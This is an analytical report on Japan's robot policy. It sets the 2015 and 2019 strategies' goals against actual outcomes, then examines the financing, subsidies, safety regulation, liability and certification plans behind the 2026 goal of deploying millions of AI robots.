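| 2015 | Market for factory robots doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 trillion yen by 2020 | Output of 0.77 trillion yen in 2020 and 0.95 trillion in 2025 |
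| 2015 | Market for other robots grows from 0.06 to 1.2 trillion yen by 2020 | Japanese companies sold about 0.33 trillion yen of service robots worldwide in 2022 |
| 2015 | Robots end care workers' risk of back pain from moving people by 2020 | 84% of residential and overnight care services had no transfer aid in 2025 |
| 2015 | Robots reach 30% use in picking, sorting and checking goods by 2020 | The logistics industry as a whole had not adopted robots by 2026 |
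| 2019 | Workplaces adapt to robots, and system integrators become more capable | Trials, but little wider use |

### Forecasts that treated needs as demand

The forecast of 2.8 trillion yen for 2020 appears in undated slides from the Association for Technical Aids, which promotes equipment for older and disabled people. The latest sources they cite are from 2010. To meet the forecast, the industry would have had to grow by almost 17% a year for ten years. Sales of industrial robots fell short of the forecast, and sales of service robots were far too small to make up the difference.

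The slides support the forecast with a list of needs. Between 2005 and 2025, Japan would gain 10.7 million older people and lose 13.1 million people of working age. About 70% of care workers had back pain, and 57,400 more bridges would pass the age of 50 by 2026. These needs were real, but they create demand only if somebody makes a machine that meets them at a price customers can pay. For example, a care home will not buy a lifting machine that is slower than two workers lifting together, even if its staff have back pain.

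The slides also explain that robots had not spread because makers had customised them for large companies' production lines and competed to have the best technology, which left small companies without robots they could use. JARA has more recently given a similar explanation for the weakness in service robots, saying that developers often started with a technology instead of a customer's problem.

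### The New Robot Strategy of 2015

The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, a cabinet body for economic policy, published the government's most ambitious earlier plan, the *New Robot Strategy*, in February 2015. The strategy called for robot projects worth 100 billion yen over five years, including private investment.

Much of the plan resembles the strategy of 2026. Officials wanted autonomous robots that small companies could easily use for several jobs. They expected deep learning to make robots more capable, and data from robots in use to improve them further. They also wanted to broaden the idea of a robot so that it could include cars, household appliances and mobile phones.

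The next table gives the main goals for 2020. A dash means that the strategy gave no starting figure.

| Area | Starting point | Goal for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Market for factory robots | 600 billion yen | 1.2 trillion yen |
| Share of assembly work using robots, large companies | about 10% | 25% |
| Share of assembly work using robots, smaller companies | – | 10% |
| Productivity growth in manufacturing | – | over 2% a year |
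| Market for robots outside manufacturing | 60 billion yen | 1.2 trillion yen |
| Use of robots in picking, sorting and checking goods | almost none | 30% |
| Productivity growth in services | 0.8% a year | 2% a year |
| Market for care robots | – | 50 billion yen |
| People willing to use robots when giving care | 59.8% | 80% |
| People willing to receive care with robots | 65.1% | 80% |
| Important or ageing infrastructure inspected and repaired with robots, sensors and similar tools | – | 20% |
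| Use of computer-aided construction | – | 30% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and food | – | Self-driving tractors at work and at least 20 new kinds of robot |

The two market goals are from the Cabinet Secretariat's *Executive Summary* (2015). The English translation of the full strategy misprints the factory figures as 60 billion and 120 billion yen.

### How close Japan came

Japan produced industrial robots worth 766.5 billion yen in 2020, according to SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan's robot orders reached ¥858.8 billion in 2020* (2021). This was about 28% more than the starting figure, which the goal was to double.

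The pandemic was not the main reason. Output in 2020 was only 1.5% lower than in 2019, when orders had already fallen by about 14%. JARA's *2019年度 事業報告書* (2020) describes a global slowdown in 2019 as the trade dispute between the United States and China began to affect the economy. In 2020, Chinese demand helped raise orders by 5.8%, according to JARA's *2020年度 事業報告書* (2021).

Output later came much closer to the 2020 goal, reaching 939.1 billion yen in 2021 and passing 1 trillion in 2022. It then fell for two years before recovering to 945.3 billion in 2025. If JARA's forecast of 1.22 trillion yen in orders for 2026 is right, orders will reach the level of the goal six years late.

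Most of this growth came from sales to factories abroad. In 2020 makers shipped robots worth 781.3 billion yen, of which only 208.5 billion yen's worth went to customers in Japan, according to JARA's *2020 Results*. The number of industrial robots at work in Japan grew by 3.4% a year, from about 300,000 in 2012, according to the 2015 strategy, to 450,455 in 2024, according to JARA's *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*. The new target requires growth of about 40% a year in the 2030s. Faster growth is possible because the target is for a different kind of robot that starts from a much lower number, but there is no precedent for it in Japan's factories.

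Japan missed its goal for robots outside manufacturing by a much wider margin. According to METI, Japanese companies sold about 330 billion yen of service robots worldwide in 2022. This figure includes exports and drones but leaves out foreign robots sold in Japan, which would count if the goal covered everything Japanese customers bought. Even so, sales would have had to be almost four times as high to reach the 1.2 trillion yen target.

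The goal, first announced by the government in 2014, required the market to grow by about 65% a year for six years. Daiwa Institute of Research (2015) pointed out that the strategy did not break down the 1.2 trillion yen. The strategy gave a goal of 50 billion yen for care robots and potential markets of 120 billion in farming, forestry and fishing and 100 billion in the food industry, which together make up less than a quarter of the total. It did not break down the starting figure of 60 billion either. The 2026 target is better documented, since the published figures for individual fields cover over two-thirds of it.

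Some of the smaller goals were easy to meet because they depended mainly on officials' own work, such as publishing about 100 examples of good practice in services. Others were hardly possible, such as using transfer robots to end back pain among care workers when most care homes didn't have one.

The productivity goals were a poor test of the robot policy. Services made up about 70% of an economy of roughly 500 trillion yen, so 1.2 trillion yen of robots would have equalled about 0.3% of service output. Productivity growth could have reached or missed 2% whether or not robots sold well.

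Under the 2015 plan, officials wanted robots for weeding, milking and feeding cattle by 2020. The 2026 roadmap includes the same jobs among its early tasks, planned for the years up to about 2030. Some machines for these jobs already exist, so the repetition suggests that too few farms use them.

The 2015 strategy may still have helped. In its report for 2019, JARA said the strategy's goals and the policies that followed, along with the labour shortage, supported companies' willingness to invest. But JARA represents the companies that gained from those policies, and the investment it describes did not prevent a fall in orders. Japanese makers' share of the Chinese robot market fell from 65% to 44% in five years, according to METI (2019), while Chinese makers' share doubled to 27%.

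### The 2019 plan for robot-friendly workplaces

By 2019 officials were paying more attention to the places where robots work. A delivery robot without arms, for example, cannot press a hotel lift's button. Its maker could add an arm and a camera, or the lift company could let the robot call the lift by radio. Radio is simpler and more reliable, but every robot maker and lift company has to use the same signal. Officials call a workplace adapted in this way "robot-friendly".

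The 2015 strategy had applied the same idea to warehouses. Its aim was for companies to use standard pallets, 1.1 metres square, because robots can load and unload identical pallets more easily. The 2019 plan extended this approach to how companies organise work and exchange data. METI also wanted industry to help technical colleges teach robotics, companies to share basic research, and Japan to develop "mega-integrators", large system integrators able to handle many kinds of problem.

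The plan led to cooperation and trials. METI's funding agency NEDO reports that a task force on putting robots to work began in fiscal 2019 and promoted robot-friendly workplaces. The liaison conference says the trials had some success. It also says the plans of 2015 and 2019 led people to treat the workplace and its rules as a matter for policy, instead of leaving each company to introduce robots alone.

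Common standards spread much less, and retail chains still differ even in how they record product data. Part of the reason is that when a hotel pays to adapt its lifts, much of the benefit goes to robot makers and to other hotels that later buy cheaper robots, so each hotel would prefer somebody else to go first.

### Why car and electronics factories suited robots

Industrial robots existed for about 20 years before they became common. American engineers built the first hydraulic ones in the early 1960s, and American car makers took an interest, but the machines did not spread. In the 1970s precise electric motors and microprocessors made better robots possible, and many Japanese machinery and electrical companies began to develop them. *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots* (Kodaira, 2024) dates their spread from 1980.

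Japan made and used more than half of the world's industrial robots in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. Its share began to fall when many manufacturers moved their factories abroad. Foreign makers have since done well in collaborative robots, which depend less on the speed and precision that Japanese companies are good at.

Car and electronics factories suited robots because they repeated the same movements so often. If programming a robot and building a fixture cost 1 million yen, this would add 5 yen to the cost of each car door for a factory making 200,000 identical doors, but more than 33,000 yen to the cost of each metal bracket for a workshop making 30. Car and electronics factories could also put up fences, deliver every part in the same position and employ engineers to keep the robots running.

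Kodaira describes how car and electronics makers also forced robot companies to improve their robots by setting strict technical requirements in the 1980s. In the 1990s, after Japan's asset bubble burst, the same customers demanded much lower prices, and weaker robot makers left the market. Domestic demand supported the industry throughout these first 20 years.

Small companies gained much less. According to the 2015 strategy, they received 22.4% of welding robot shipments by value and only 0.1% of shipments of robots for general assembly. Most of the 18 fields in the new plan have many small sites and varied work, which makes them more like these small companies than like a car factory.

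This history partly supports both sides of the argument about the new target. Robots disappointed people for two decades, then spread rapidly once the parts and electronics were good enough, and AI might have a similar effect now. But robots in the 1980s also had rich customers who ordered in bulk and had their own engineers, and a better robot does not give a small shop the money to do the same or the engineers.

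### The official explanation

In the 2026 strategy, the liaison conference credits the earlier plans with improving cooperation between companies, universities and government, but says large-scale production, wide use and continuous operation fell short of officials' hopes. It gives two main reasons.

The first is that system integrators did not become capable enough in workplaces where tasks are hard to automate. Integrators choose the machines, fit them into the customer's work and adjust them when something changes. Officials add that companies developed too few standards and common parts and shared too little of what they learned, so success at one site did little to help the next.

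The second reason is that robot makers never had enough orders to support steady production or a service network, so the market stayed small. Officials also criticise their own method of developing and testing the technology before encouraging customers to buy it. They now want to plan supply and demand together.

This review does not mention the goal of 1.2 trillion yen for robots outside manufacturing, or compare any other 2020 goal with the result. Officials have promised to track progress against the new targets, but their promise would be more convincing if they had first published a full account of the earlier results.

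The 2015 strategy had already warned that Japan had too few system integrators and that those it had were not good enough. It promised to make the market for their services grow faster than the market for robots, and called for more than 1,000 kinds of compatible hardware to be on sale. Officials therefore knew about two of the main problems 11 years ago. Either their measures were too weak, or the problems were harder to solve than they thought.

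### Integrators, customers and unwanted robots

A review of 200 Japanese and foreign cases supports the official view of integrators. Shinichiro Sanji of the NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting, who presented it in January 2020, concluded that the gains depended heavily on the integrator's experience and just as much on the customer's knowledge, which the official review hardly discusses. Companies also gained more when they improved the whole process instead of one step. For example, a robot that packs boxes twice as fast doesn't increase output if a person still labels them at the old speed.

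METI's robot policy office described the customers' part in more detail in June 2025. Some small manufacturers leave all the planning to the integrator and don't say clearly what they need, so the finished system is nothing like the one they imagined. Some ask for more automation than they can afford. Others receive a system too complicated for their staff. When the robot stops or the product changes, nobody knows what to do, and the company goes back to working by hand.

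The same slides show that a small company can use robots successfully. Arikawa, a metal-pressing company in Kanazawa, could not find enough workers, so it installed two collaborative robots to load one press. Output from the pressing process rose by 9%. The company had recruited nobody in the previous two years but hired seven people in the next three, including some who had seen the robots on a factory tour. METI chose the case to promote robots, and other factors may have helped recruitment, but it suggests that robots can benefit a small employer beyond the hours of work they save.

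NEDO's 2023 action plan describes a wider gap between Japan's robots and what workplaces needed. The gap remained even though Japan had carried out more than 30 public-private development projects since the 2015 strategy, and the robots and their parts had improved. NEDO attributes this to a robot being only one part of a system. An excellent gripper is of little use to a warehouse until somebody connects it to the stock records, arranges the shelves and decides who will clear a jam.

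Mori (2020), in *Recent Status on Robot Industry in Japan*, noted a stream of new robots and tests from about 2018, but thought Japan could hardly claim to have had the "robot revolution" that the strategy had promised. A robot can succeed in a trial and still be impractical for a business. During a trial, the developer's engineers are often on site and the customer may pay little or nothing, while a company that buys the robot has to run it with its own staff and at its own expense.

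Some robots failed because they didn't do enough useful work. Honda introduced its walking humanoid Asimo in 2000, but early humanoids remained extremely expensive and impractical, and companies used them mainly to advertise other products, according to *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*, a series by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. SoftBank's talking humanoid Pepper also became famous, but SoftBank stopped making it in 2020 because too few customers wanted it. More integrators would not have helped, because Asimo was never a practical product and Pepper could do very little physical work.

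The 2015 strategy addressed this risk. It said that a humanoid able to lift people like a human carer might be possible, but that care homes could not afford one. It called instead for simple, cheap devices with only the functions that homes needed. Transfer aids and communication robots remain rare in care homes, so good advice about products was evidently not enough.

Serving robots are the best evidence against blaming weak demand. Skylark installed thousands of Chinese BellaBots while Japanese makers complained of a small market, so there were customers for a useful robot at an acceptable price. Demand was probably low in other fields partly because the robots on offer were too expensive or not useful enough. Officials are right that larger orders would have lowered prices, but orders alone would not have made Pepper able to wait tables.

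### What has changed since 2015, and what has not

AI is the most important change because it could remove the disadvantage that kept robots in large factories. METI's robot policy office describes three stages in how people instruct robots. In the first, a specialist teaches the robot each movement. In the second, an ordinary employee tells the robot what to do and the AI works out the movements. In the third, a person only states the goal. Small workshops mainly need the second stage to work reliably.

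The 2015 strategy also expected a great deal from AI. It mentioned critics who saw a huge gap between what robots and people could do and warned against expecting a dramatic leap in the medium term. No such leap had happened by 2020. The case for high expectations is stronger now because robots have folded laundry in unfamiliar homes and worked for months in a car factory, though usually at one task that their developers had prepared.

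Prices have also fallen, but humanoids still do few jobs without help. IEEE RAS is therefore too optimistic when it says that cheaper motors that give way when pushed, 3D printing and more general AI have largely overcome the obstacles that kept humanoids out of the market.

Japan's working-age population fell from 79.01 million in October 2013, the figure used in the 2015 strategy, to 73.29 million in March 2026. Labour is therefore scarcer, which gives employers a stronger reason to buy robots that work well but does not improve the ones that don't. Employers already had trouble finding staff in the late 2010s, and the service goal still failed.

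The remaining obstacles have more to do with skills and standards than with the robot itself. Small companies still lack people who can plan and maintain a system, and many common standards are missing. AI may reduce the need for integrators by letting staff instruct a robot in ordinary language, but somebody must still rearrange the workplace, check that it is safe and connect the robot to other machines. In June 2025 METI's robot office noted that no safety standard yet existed for mobile robots with arms that work in the same space as people.

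The earlier failures are therefore more reason to doubt that small employers will adopt AI robots quickly than to doubt what the robots will be able to do. Repeat orders would be an early sign of real change. A shop that takes one robot for a subsidised trial may only be curious, but if it pays the full price for five more a year later, it has probably found that they save work.

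## How the government plans to get robots bought and permitted

At the unit costs METI cites, 10 million AI robots would cost 45 to 60 trillion yen. The government does not intend to pay for most of them, but hopes to make robots cheaper, less risky to order and legal to use in more places.

### Why makers and buyers wait for each other

Suppose a company spends 20 billion yen designing a robot and equipping a factory, then 3 million yen on parts and labour for each machine. If it sells 2,000 robots, it must charge 13 million yen each to cover its costs. If it sells 50,000, it can charge 3.4 million. Many supermarkets might buy at the lower price, but the maker can't offer that price until it is confident of selling 50,000. Both the supermarkets and the maker have good reason to wait, which is why the strategy calls the situation a vicious circle.

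Uncertainty about the technology makes buyers and makers more cautious, according to the government's investment plan of 21 July, 内閣府's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026). A shop owner who expects a much better robot in two years has a reason to wait, even if today's price is fair. A maker has a similar reason to delay building a factory for a model that a rival may soon overtake.

The government has four main remedies: trials that produce data, protection for large buyers, public purchases and a shared test centre.

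### Trials that produce data

In the trial phase, the liaison conference wants to support robots that help developers collect data, test their systems and improve their AI models. It is looking for "teaching customers", companies that work with a developer from the design stage until they use the robot in normal business. These customers explain which functions they need and help write down what experienced staff know. The conference plans to give support mainly to promising projects by companies willing to go first.

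Tying support to data means a failed trial can still be useful. If a warehouse robot drops one box in 20, no customer will want it, but the developer may learn what to fix from recordings of the drops.

Japan has already paid for many robot trials that led to few sales, and a developer paid to collect data has less reason to care whether the customer would buy the robot. Officials could reduce this risk by paying part of the grant only if the customer places a paid order.

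Trials would also be more useful if customers could compare the results. According to the roadmap, the security industry has no objective measure of how much labour a robot saves. Officials therefore plan common measures of how often a person has to step in, how many problems the robot detects, how many false alarms it raises and how steadily it moves. Other fields need something similar. A shop owner can work out the cost of 12 interruptions a night, but can do little with a maker's promise of "high performance".

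### Protecting large buyers from losses

Once a robot is ready for wide use, officials want large customers to commit to several years of purchases. In return, the government would reduce their risk, though in the July investment plan it promises only to consider how.

For example, a retail chain might order 5,000 robots at 4.5 million yen each, or 22.5 billion yen in total, expecting each robot to save 750 hours of work a year. If each saved only 400 hours, then at 1,200 yen an hour the chain would save 2.1 billion yen a year less than it expected. If the state had agreed to cover half of any shortfall, it would pay the chain 1.05 billion yen a year. If the robots worked as promised, the state would pay nothing, and the maker could have used the large order to finance a factory.

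This could be much cheaper than subsidising every robot. But a chain that bears only half the loss may test the robots less carefully, and it could exaggerate the shortfall to collect more money. The state would need to check the hours saved and cap its payments.

Helping large companies would also change current policy in retail, where only smaller ones can get subsidies. Officials may find it hard to justify subsidising a profitable chain while a family shop struggles, even if the chain's order lowers the price of robots for both.

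### The state as a steady customer

The government also plans to buy robots itself for disaster response, construction, defence and research. Officials call this "anchor tenancy", meaning the state acts as a reliable customer while private demand is still weak.

Under the strategy, fire services will test robots, and those that prove safe and effective will go into model projects and then to fire stations. The Self-Defense Forces will also test robots and send back data to improve the AI, while the government greatly expands defence research and considers larger purchases. In construction, officials will use on-site trials to decide whether to change the standards for design and building work.

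Public orders are more predictable than private ones, but they may be too small to make robots much cheaper. If public bodies bought 5,000 robots a year at 6 million yen each, they would spend 30 billion yen a year. Those orders could keep a small production line busy, but they would make up less than 6% of the 87,500 robots a year that Japan needs to reach 350,000 by 2030. The roadmap also suggests that public bodies could share police robots to save money, which would reduce orders further.

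Public bodies may also want specialised robots. A robot that enters a burning building has to withstand heat, water and falling debris, and a supermarket won't pay for that protection. Shops would benefit only from parts that their own robots also use, such as motors, sensors and navigation software.

The state has more influence in construction because public bodies can change their contracts as well as buy robots. The roadmap calls for new standards for estimating the cost of public works and for checking work done by robots. A contractor gains little from a measuring robot if the city prices a job as though people will do it all by hand and its inspectors accept only manual measurements. The city could create demand for robots by changing those two rules, without buying any itself.

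### A shared test centre

The fourth remedy is a national centre where robot makers, customers and system integrators can work together. The liaison conference wants it to have full-size copies of workplaces such as factories and warehouses, and of harsher places such as disaster sites and nuclear plants being dismantled. It would also have computers to store recordings, train models and run simulations. The July investment plan adds shops, care settings and homes to the list of places where the robots might eventually work.

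The centre would help start-ups most. A company with 30 employees can't build its own warehouse to test a robot, and the operator of a real warehouse may not let an unfinished machine near its staff. At the centre, several companies could test their robots on the same shelves with the same boxes, so buyers could compare the results.

Even a good replica of a shop is easier for a robot to work in than a real one, because obstacles such as a pram in the aisle appear only if the testers put them there. The centre can cheaply rule out bad robots, but buyers still need to run trials in their own buildings. The strategy gives no opening date for the centre, which matters because the first large wave of robots is due before 2030.

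### The purchase bill and the 10.5 trillion yen

The estimate of 45 to 60 trillion yen uses the McKinsey unit costs that METI cites, $30,000 for a Chinese robot and $40,000 for a Western one. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is 4.5 million or 6 million yen per robot. The table compares the estimate with some of the money announced so far.

| | Trillion yen | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million robots at $30,000 | 45 | The robots alone |
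| 10 million robots at $40,000 | 60 | The robots alone |
| Public and private investment in physical AI, to fiscal 2040 | 10.5 | Research, factories, AI models and robot purchases |
| METI's aid for Noetra's project, fiscal 2026 | 0.387 | A general AI model |
| METI's two robot projects, fiscal 2024 extra budget | 0.031 | Open software, robot data and models |

Prime Minister Takaichi announced the 10.5 trillion yen on 24 June, according to the prime minister's office. It is an estimate of what the government and companies will invest together, not a public budget. Takaichi also gave a figure of 78.5 trillion yen, but 68 trillion of that is for semiconductors, which also go into cars, data centres and many other products.

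The 10.5 trillion yen has to pay for research, factories and AI models as well as robots. Even if companies and the government spent all of it on robots, it would buy only between a sixth and a quarter of the 10 million, since it comes to 1.05 million yen, or $7,000, for each one.

The two figures measure different things, though. The bill is based on manufacturing costs for fairly advanced robots, and leaves out the maker's profit, installation and repairs. But many of the 10 million may be simple machines that cost much less. If each robot cost $15,900, the price of a BellaBot serving robot, all 10 million would cost about 24 trillion yen.

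The investment figure is also a rough estimate. Officials asked leading companies and industry bodies about their plans and added up the answers, according to the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*. Where there were too many companies to ask, or companies had no plans that far ahead, officials extrapolated from market growth and other trends. They based the government's share on fixed assumptions about how much the state pays at each stage of development. A supermarket chain is unlikely to know in 2026 how many robots it will buy in 2038, so the estimate could easily miss much of the later demand.

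The investment plan separately lists self-driving technology (8.2 trillion yen), advanced medical devices including robotics (11.6 trillion), next-generation warehouses (0.6 trillion) and data centres. Some of this money may pay for machines that count towards the 10 million.

These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. If the number of robots grows by the same percentage each year, from 350,000 in 2030 to 10 million in 2040, Japan would add about 2.85 million in the last year. At 4.5 million yen each, they would cost about 12.8 trillion yen, more than the total investment estimated for all 15 years. Either officials expect most of the robots to be very cheap, or the two targets rest on different assumptions.

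Japan could still afford the robots if they worked well. They would cost 3.2 to 4.3 trillion yen a year over 14 years. The business federation Keidanren has set a goal of 250 trillion yen of domestic investment in fiscal 2040, so even spending 12.8 trillion yen on robots that year would take up about 5% of the total. Whether each buyer would get its money back matters more.

### Paying for more than one year at a time

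METI's two robot projects in the table were funded by an extra budget, which the government passes during the year on top of the normal one. Takaichi has criticised the country's reliance on such budgets because companies can't predict them. A subsidy that may end in 2028 is of little help to a company deciding whether to open a robot factory in 2029.

Companies that work on physical AI made a similar point to Takaichi on 12 November. According to 日本時事新聞, they asked for support from development to mass production, and for several years of help with robot purchases. Takaichi told the minister for the growth strategy to reflect their requests in the action plan due by the end of the year.

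The government plans to create a special account, separate from the general budget, that can commit money for several years. It would use extra profits from the Bank of Japan's faster sale of its exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares. Takaichi said on 6 November that the government would borrow against those profits to spend the money sooner.

Robots may not receive much of the account's money. The account is for projects in fields such as those most important to economic security, and Takaichi left the choice of projects to the fiscal 2027 budget process. The draft action plan of 8 December covers 55 products and technologies and gives priority to 28, including AI and semiconductors, according to *Japan Eyes Deploying 350,000 AI Robots by 2030*. Robot makers will therefore have to compete for funding with chip factories, which need far more money.

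### Would a robot pay for itself in a small workshop?

A workshop with 20 employees is considering buying a robot that carries parts and loads machines. The price below is McKinsey's lower unit cost, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Item | Yen |
|---|---|
| Robot | 4.5 million |
| Installation and changes to the workshop | 1.5 million |
| Wages saved per year (750 hours at 1,200 yen) | 900,000 |
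| Repairs, software and insurance per year | 300,000 |
| Net saving per year | 600,000 |

The workshop would need ten years to recover its 6 million yen, but the robot lasts only eight. A subsidy covering half the initial cost would cut the payback time to five years. The next table shows what happens if the robot is used differently or labour costs more.

| Situation | Net saving per year | Payback without subsidy | Payback with half paid |
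|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hours saved at 1,200 yen | 180,000 yen | 33 years | 17 years |
| 750 hours saved at 1,200 yen | 600,000 yen | 10 years | 5 years |
| 750 hours saved at 1,800 yen | 1,050,000 yen | 5.7 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,500 hours saved at 1,200 yen | 1,500,000 yen | 4 years | 2 years |

Doubling the hours a robot saves does more to make it worth buying than subsidising half its cost. A subsidy makes the biggest difference for robots that are almost worth buying without one. It isn't enough to justify buying the robot that saves 400 hours, and buyers may not need it for the one that saves 1,500. Officials could therefore waste a lot of money by giving every buyer the same percentage subsidy.

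The calculation assumes that the workshop can turn saved hours into money. If the employee just has less to do, the wage bill stays the same. But if the owner has been turning down orders for lack of staff, 750 extra hours could be worth much more than 900,000 yen.

### Why small companies hold back

A workshop with sales of 200 million yen and a profit margin of 3% earns 6 million yen a year, the same as the robot's initial cost, so one bad purchase could wipe out a year's profit. A large manufacturer can try ten robots, keep the four that work and learn from the rest.

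METI's estimates of what robots could do may be too optimistic for small companies. Its October 2025 slides rate production, construction, sales, cleaning and several other kinds of work as highly suitable for AI and robots. But according to a note in the slides, the ratings show where robots would make economic sense in 2040 at a company of about 500 people. A company with 20 employees has fewer hours of each task for a robot to do and fewer people who can look after it.

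Hotels make low profits, and small ones can't easily predict what it will cost to connect a robot to the lifts and the booking system. An owner may get a firm price for the robot and then discover that the lift company charges just as much to connect it. Officials want standard connections partly for this reason.

According to the roadmap, government support mostly helps with start-up costs, but many security robots come with a monthly fee that includes maintenance. This puts companies that would rather rent at a disadvantage.

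In the workshop example, buying the robot costs 1.05 million yen a year, counting upkeep and the initial 6 million yen spread over eight years. A subsidy for half the initial cost reduces this to 675,000 yen. If renting also cost 1.05 million yen a year and the subsidy did not cover it, the workshop would gain 225,000 yen a year by buying but lose 150,000 yen by renting.

Renting is much safer than buying if the robot turns out to be useless. If a workshop gives it up after a year because it saves no work, an owner who bought it with a subsidy has lost 3.3 million yen, including upkeep, while one who rented it has lost 1.05 million and can send it back. The current subsidies can therefore push a cautious owner into the riskier choice. Ministries are discussing support for monthly services and more flexible use of existing subsidies.

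Takaichi also told ministers on 30 June to expand plans for labour-saving investment in 12 industries, the prime minister's office reported. The plans extend beyond robots, and the one for retail includes AI that forecasts demand and places orders. This software may be a better first purchase for a small shop than a robot because it has no mechanical parts to repair.

### Fences around robots

Japanese workplace rules generally require a fence or similar protection around an industrial robot if its rated output is above 80 watts and it could endanger workers. The roadmap lists this requirement as an obstacle in 15 of the 16 fields it has pages on.

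The limit is low for a machine that does heavy work. Lifting a 20-kilogram box at half a metre a second takes about 98 watts, not counting the weight of the robot's arm. A fence is reasonable for a welding arm that stays in one place, but a robot couldn't carry boxes through a shop if it had to stay behind one.

The rule allows some robots to work without fences, because it applies only to those that could endanger workers. An employer can more easily show that an arm is safe if it always makes the same movements at low speed. An AI robot makes new movements, so the employer would have to show that even an unexpected one could not hurt anybody.

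In May 2026 an expert panel was still identifying what the government needs to decide about self-operating and remotely controlled machines, including employers' duties, operators' skills and the technical standard a machine should meet for each kind of work. Officials will use the results to consider rules for individual machines, including AI robots. Construction has already had safety rules for automated building work since March 2025, and officials are now testing and improving them on real sites.

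### Charging robots at night

Officials have not yet clarified how the fire law and local fire-prevention rules apply when several robots charge with nobody present. Their lithium-ion batteries can catch fire. If a warehouse has to keep an employee there overnight to watch its robots charge, it loses much of the labour it hoped to save.

Officials plan to collect cases from factories and warehouses, then explain how companies can charge robots and still meet the fire standards. Clear instructions on charger spacing, smoke detectors and automatic shut-offs may be enough without a new law, and they would help small companies that can't afford a fire-safety consultant.

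### Robots on public roads

Security robots have to follow traffic law on public roads and in open spaces that people use like roads. If a robot counts as a "remotely operated small vehicle", a person has to operate it from a distance. A company saves no labour if each robot needs its own operator, because that operator replaces the guard. It would save most of the labour if one person could supervise ten robots.

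Robots may also have to meet two overlapping sets of safety requirements. In slides from April 2026, METI warned that if the Japanese standard JIS B 8445 became compulsory, makers would need new certification for every new version. If each certification cost 2 million yen and a maker updated its robot every month, the annual cost would be 240,000 yen per robot with 100 robots in use, but only 2,400 yen with 10,000. The rule would therefore be hardest on new makers with few sales.

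Officials intend to clarify which standard applies, avoid double regulation and set safety conditions that don't cancel out the labour savings. They also have to settle the rules for four-legged robots that walk on public roads between a building site and its office.

### What the cameras record

A delivery robot's cameras may record a hotel guest's face and room when the guest opens the door. The robot needs cameras to avoid hitting people, but the hotel has no clear rules on what it may do with the pictures. The problem is worse if the robot's maker wants to use them to train its AI, because the guest has not obviously agreed to that.

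The roadmap includes plans for rules on who is responsible for such recordings, whom guests should contact after a leak and how compensation should work. Robots that inspect bridges and power plants raise the same issue when they film passers-by. Officials want technology for care homes that processes sensitive pictures on site. This protects residents better but limits what developers elsewhere can learn from the recordings.

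### Who pays when something breaks?

Hotels also don't know who should pay if a robot damages a guest's suitcase. In a shipyard, a faulty movement could injure a welder or damage a ship worth many times more than the robot.

As with a fall in a care home, the cause may be hard to find. The maker may have updated the AI model the night before, an integrator may have adapted it to the site, and an employee may have given an unclear instruction.

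For shipyards, officials want robots to record their sensor readings and the AI's decisions so that investigators can check what happened. They also want clearer responsibilities for makers, integrators and users. For hotels, they plan to divide responsibility among the hotel, the robot company and the maintenance company.

Records will help only if someone other than the maker can read them. Even then, they might show that the robot detected the suitcase and moved anyway, but not why. It would be simpler for the maker or the hotel to pay the guest first, perhaps through an insurer, and settle the cause later. Guests would get their money quickly, and a small hotel would know its maximum loss before it ordered the robot.

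### Other rules that get in the way

The roadmap lists several smaller problems. The table gives the position in May 2026.

| Rules | Example | What officials were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection in buildings | A warehouse robot crosses a line where a fire shutter has to close | Planning standard designs that keep the space clear when an alarm sounds |
| Radio use | A robot that marks out floors needs a faster, longer-range link to its measuring instrument | Clarifying which wireless systems and conditions are suitable |
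| Drone flights | A builder doesn't know whether an inspection flight inside an unfinished building needs permission | Clarifying when companies have to apply |
| Police robots | Somebody passes off another robot as a police patrol robot | Considering publicity so that residents recognise the real ones |
| Factory land | A factory can't expand for automation because it must keep enough green space | Seeking to pass a law that gives local governments more freedom |

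Most of the plans would clarify existing rules, which is usually faster than passing a law. But a robot that works in a hotel, crosses a road and charges overnight may need clarification from several ministries. On 1 October Takaichi asked ministers to agree on general principles for AI-related regulatory reform by the end of the year, according to the prime minister's office. Common principles could keep the ministries from giving contradictory guidance on the same robot.

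### Safety certificates and international standards

The government wants to set up safety certification for AI robots and may make it a condition of support for buyers. It is also considering a wider role for JC-STAR, an existing security label for internet-connected products. In July the investment plan still listed certification as something to consider with AISI, a Japanese body that develops ways to assess AI safety.

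A trusted certificate would help small buyers most, since a restaurant can't test whether a robot will stop for a toddler. Linking it to subsidies would give makers a strong reason to get their robots certified. But if the certificate is slow or expensive to get, established companies will cope better than start-ups, and Japan could end up with safer robots but less competition. Officials would also have to make sure someone can issue certificates before buyers need them to get subsidies.

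Frequent updates are the hardest part of certifying an AI robot. One solution is to put strict limits on speed and force in a separate safety system that the AI cannot change. The maker could then improve how the robot picks up bottles without repeating every test, as long as the limits stayed the same. This would not cover every danger, because a robot within those limits can still spill boiling soup.

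Mobile robots also need standards suited to the places where they work. In April 2026 METI said there was still no clear safety standard for mobile robots on building sites. Pressing a robot's emergency button cuts its power. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely when this happens, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and may fall on the person who pressed the button.

Engineers began work in 2025 on ISO 25785-1, an international standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. If Japan bases its certificate on international standards, its makers can use much of the same test evidence abroad, and foreign makers can enter Japan more easily. A purely Japanese test might protect domestic companies for a while, but it would make exporting more expensive.

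Officials could certify simpler robots before they finish the rules for humanoids, starting with wheeled machines that carry loads and patrol, then adding tests for arms and legs. This would fit the roadmap's order of tasks. Makers would also learn early whether their robots qualify, which they need to know if Japan is to install tens of thousands of robots a year before 2030.
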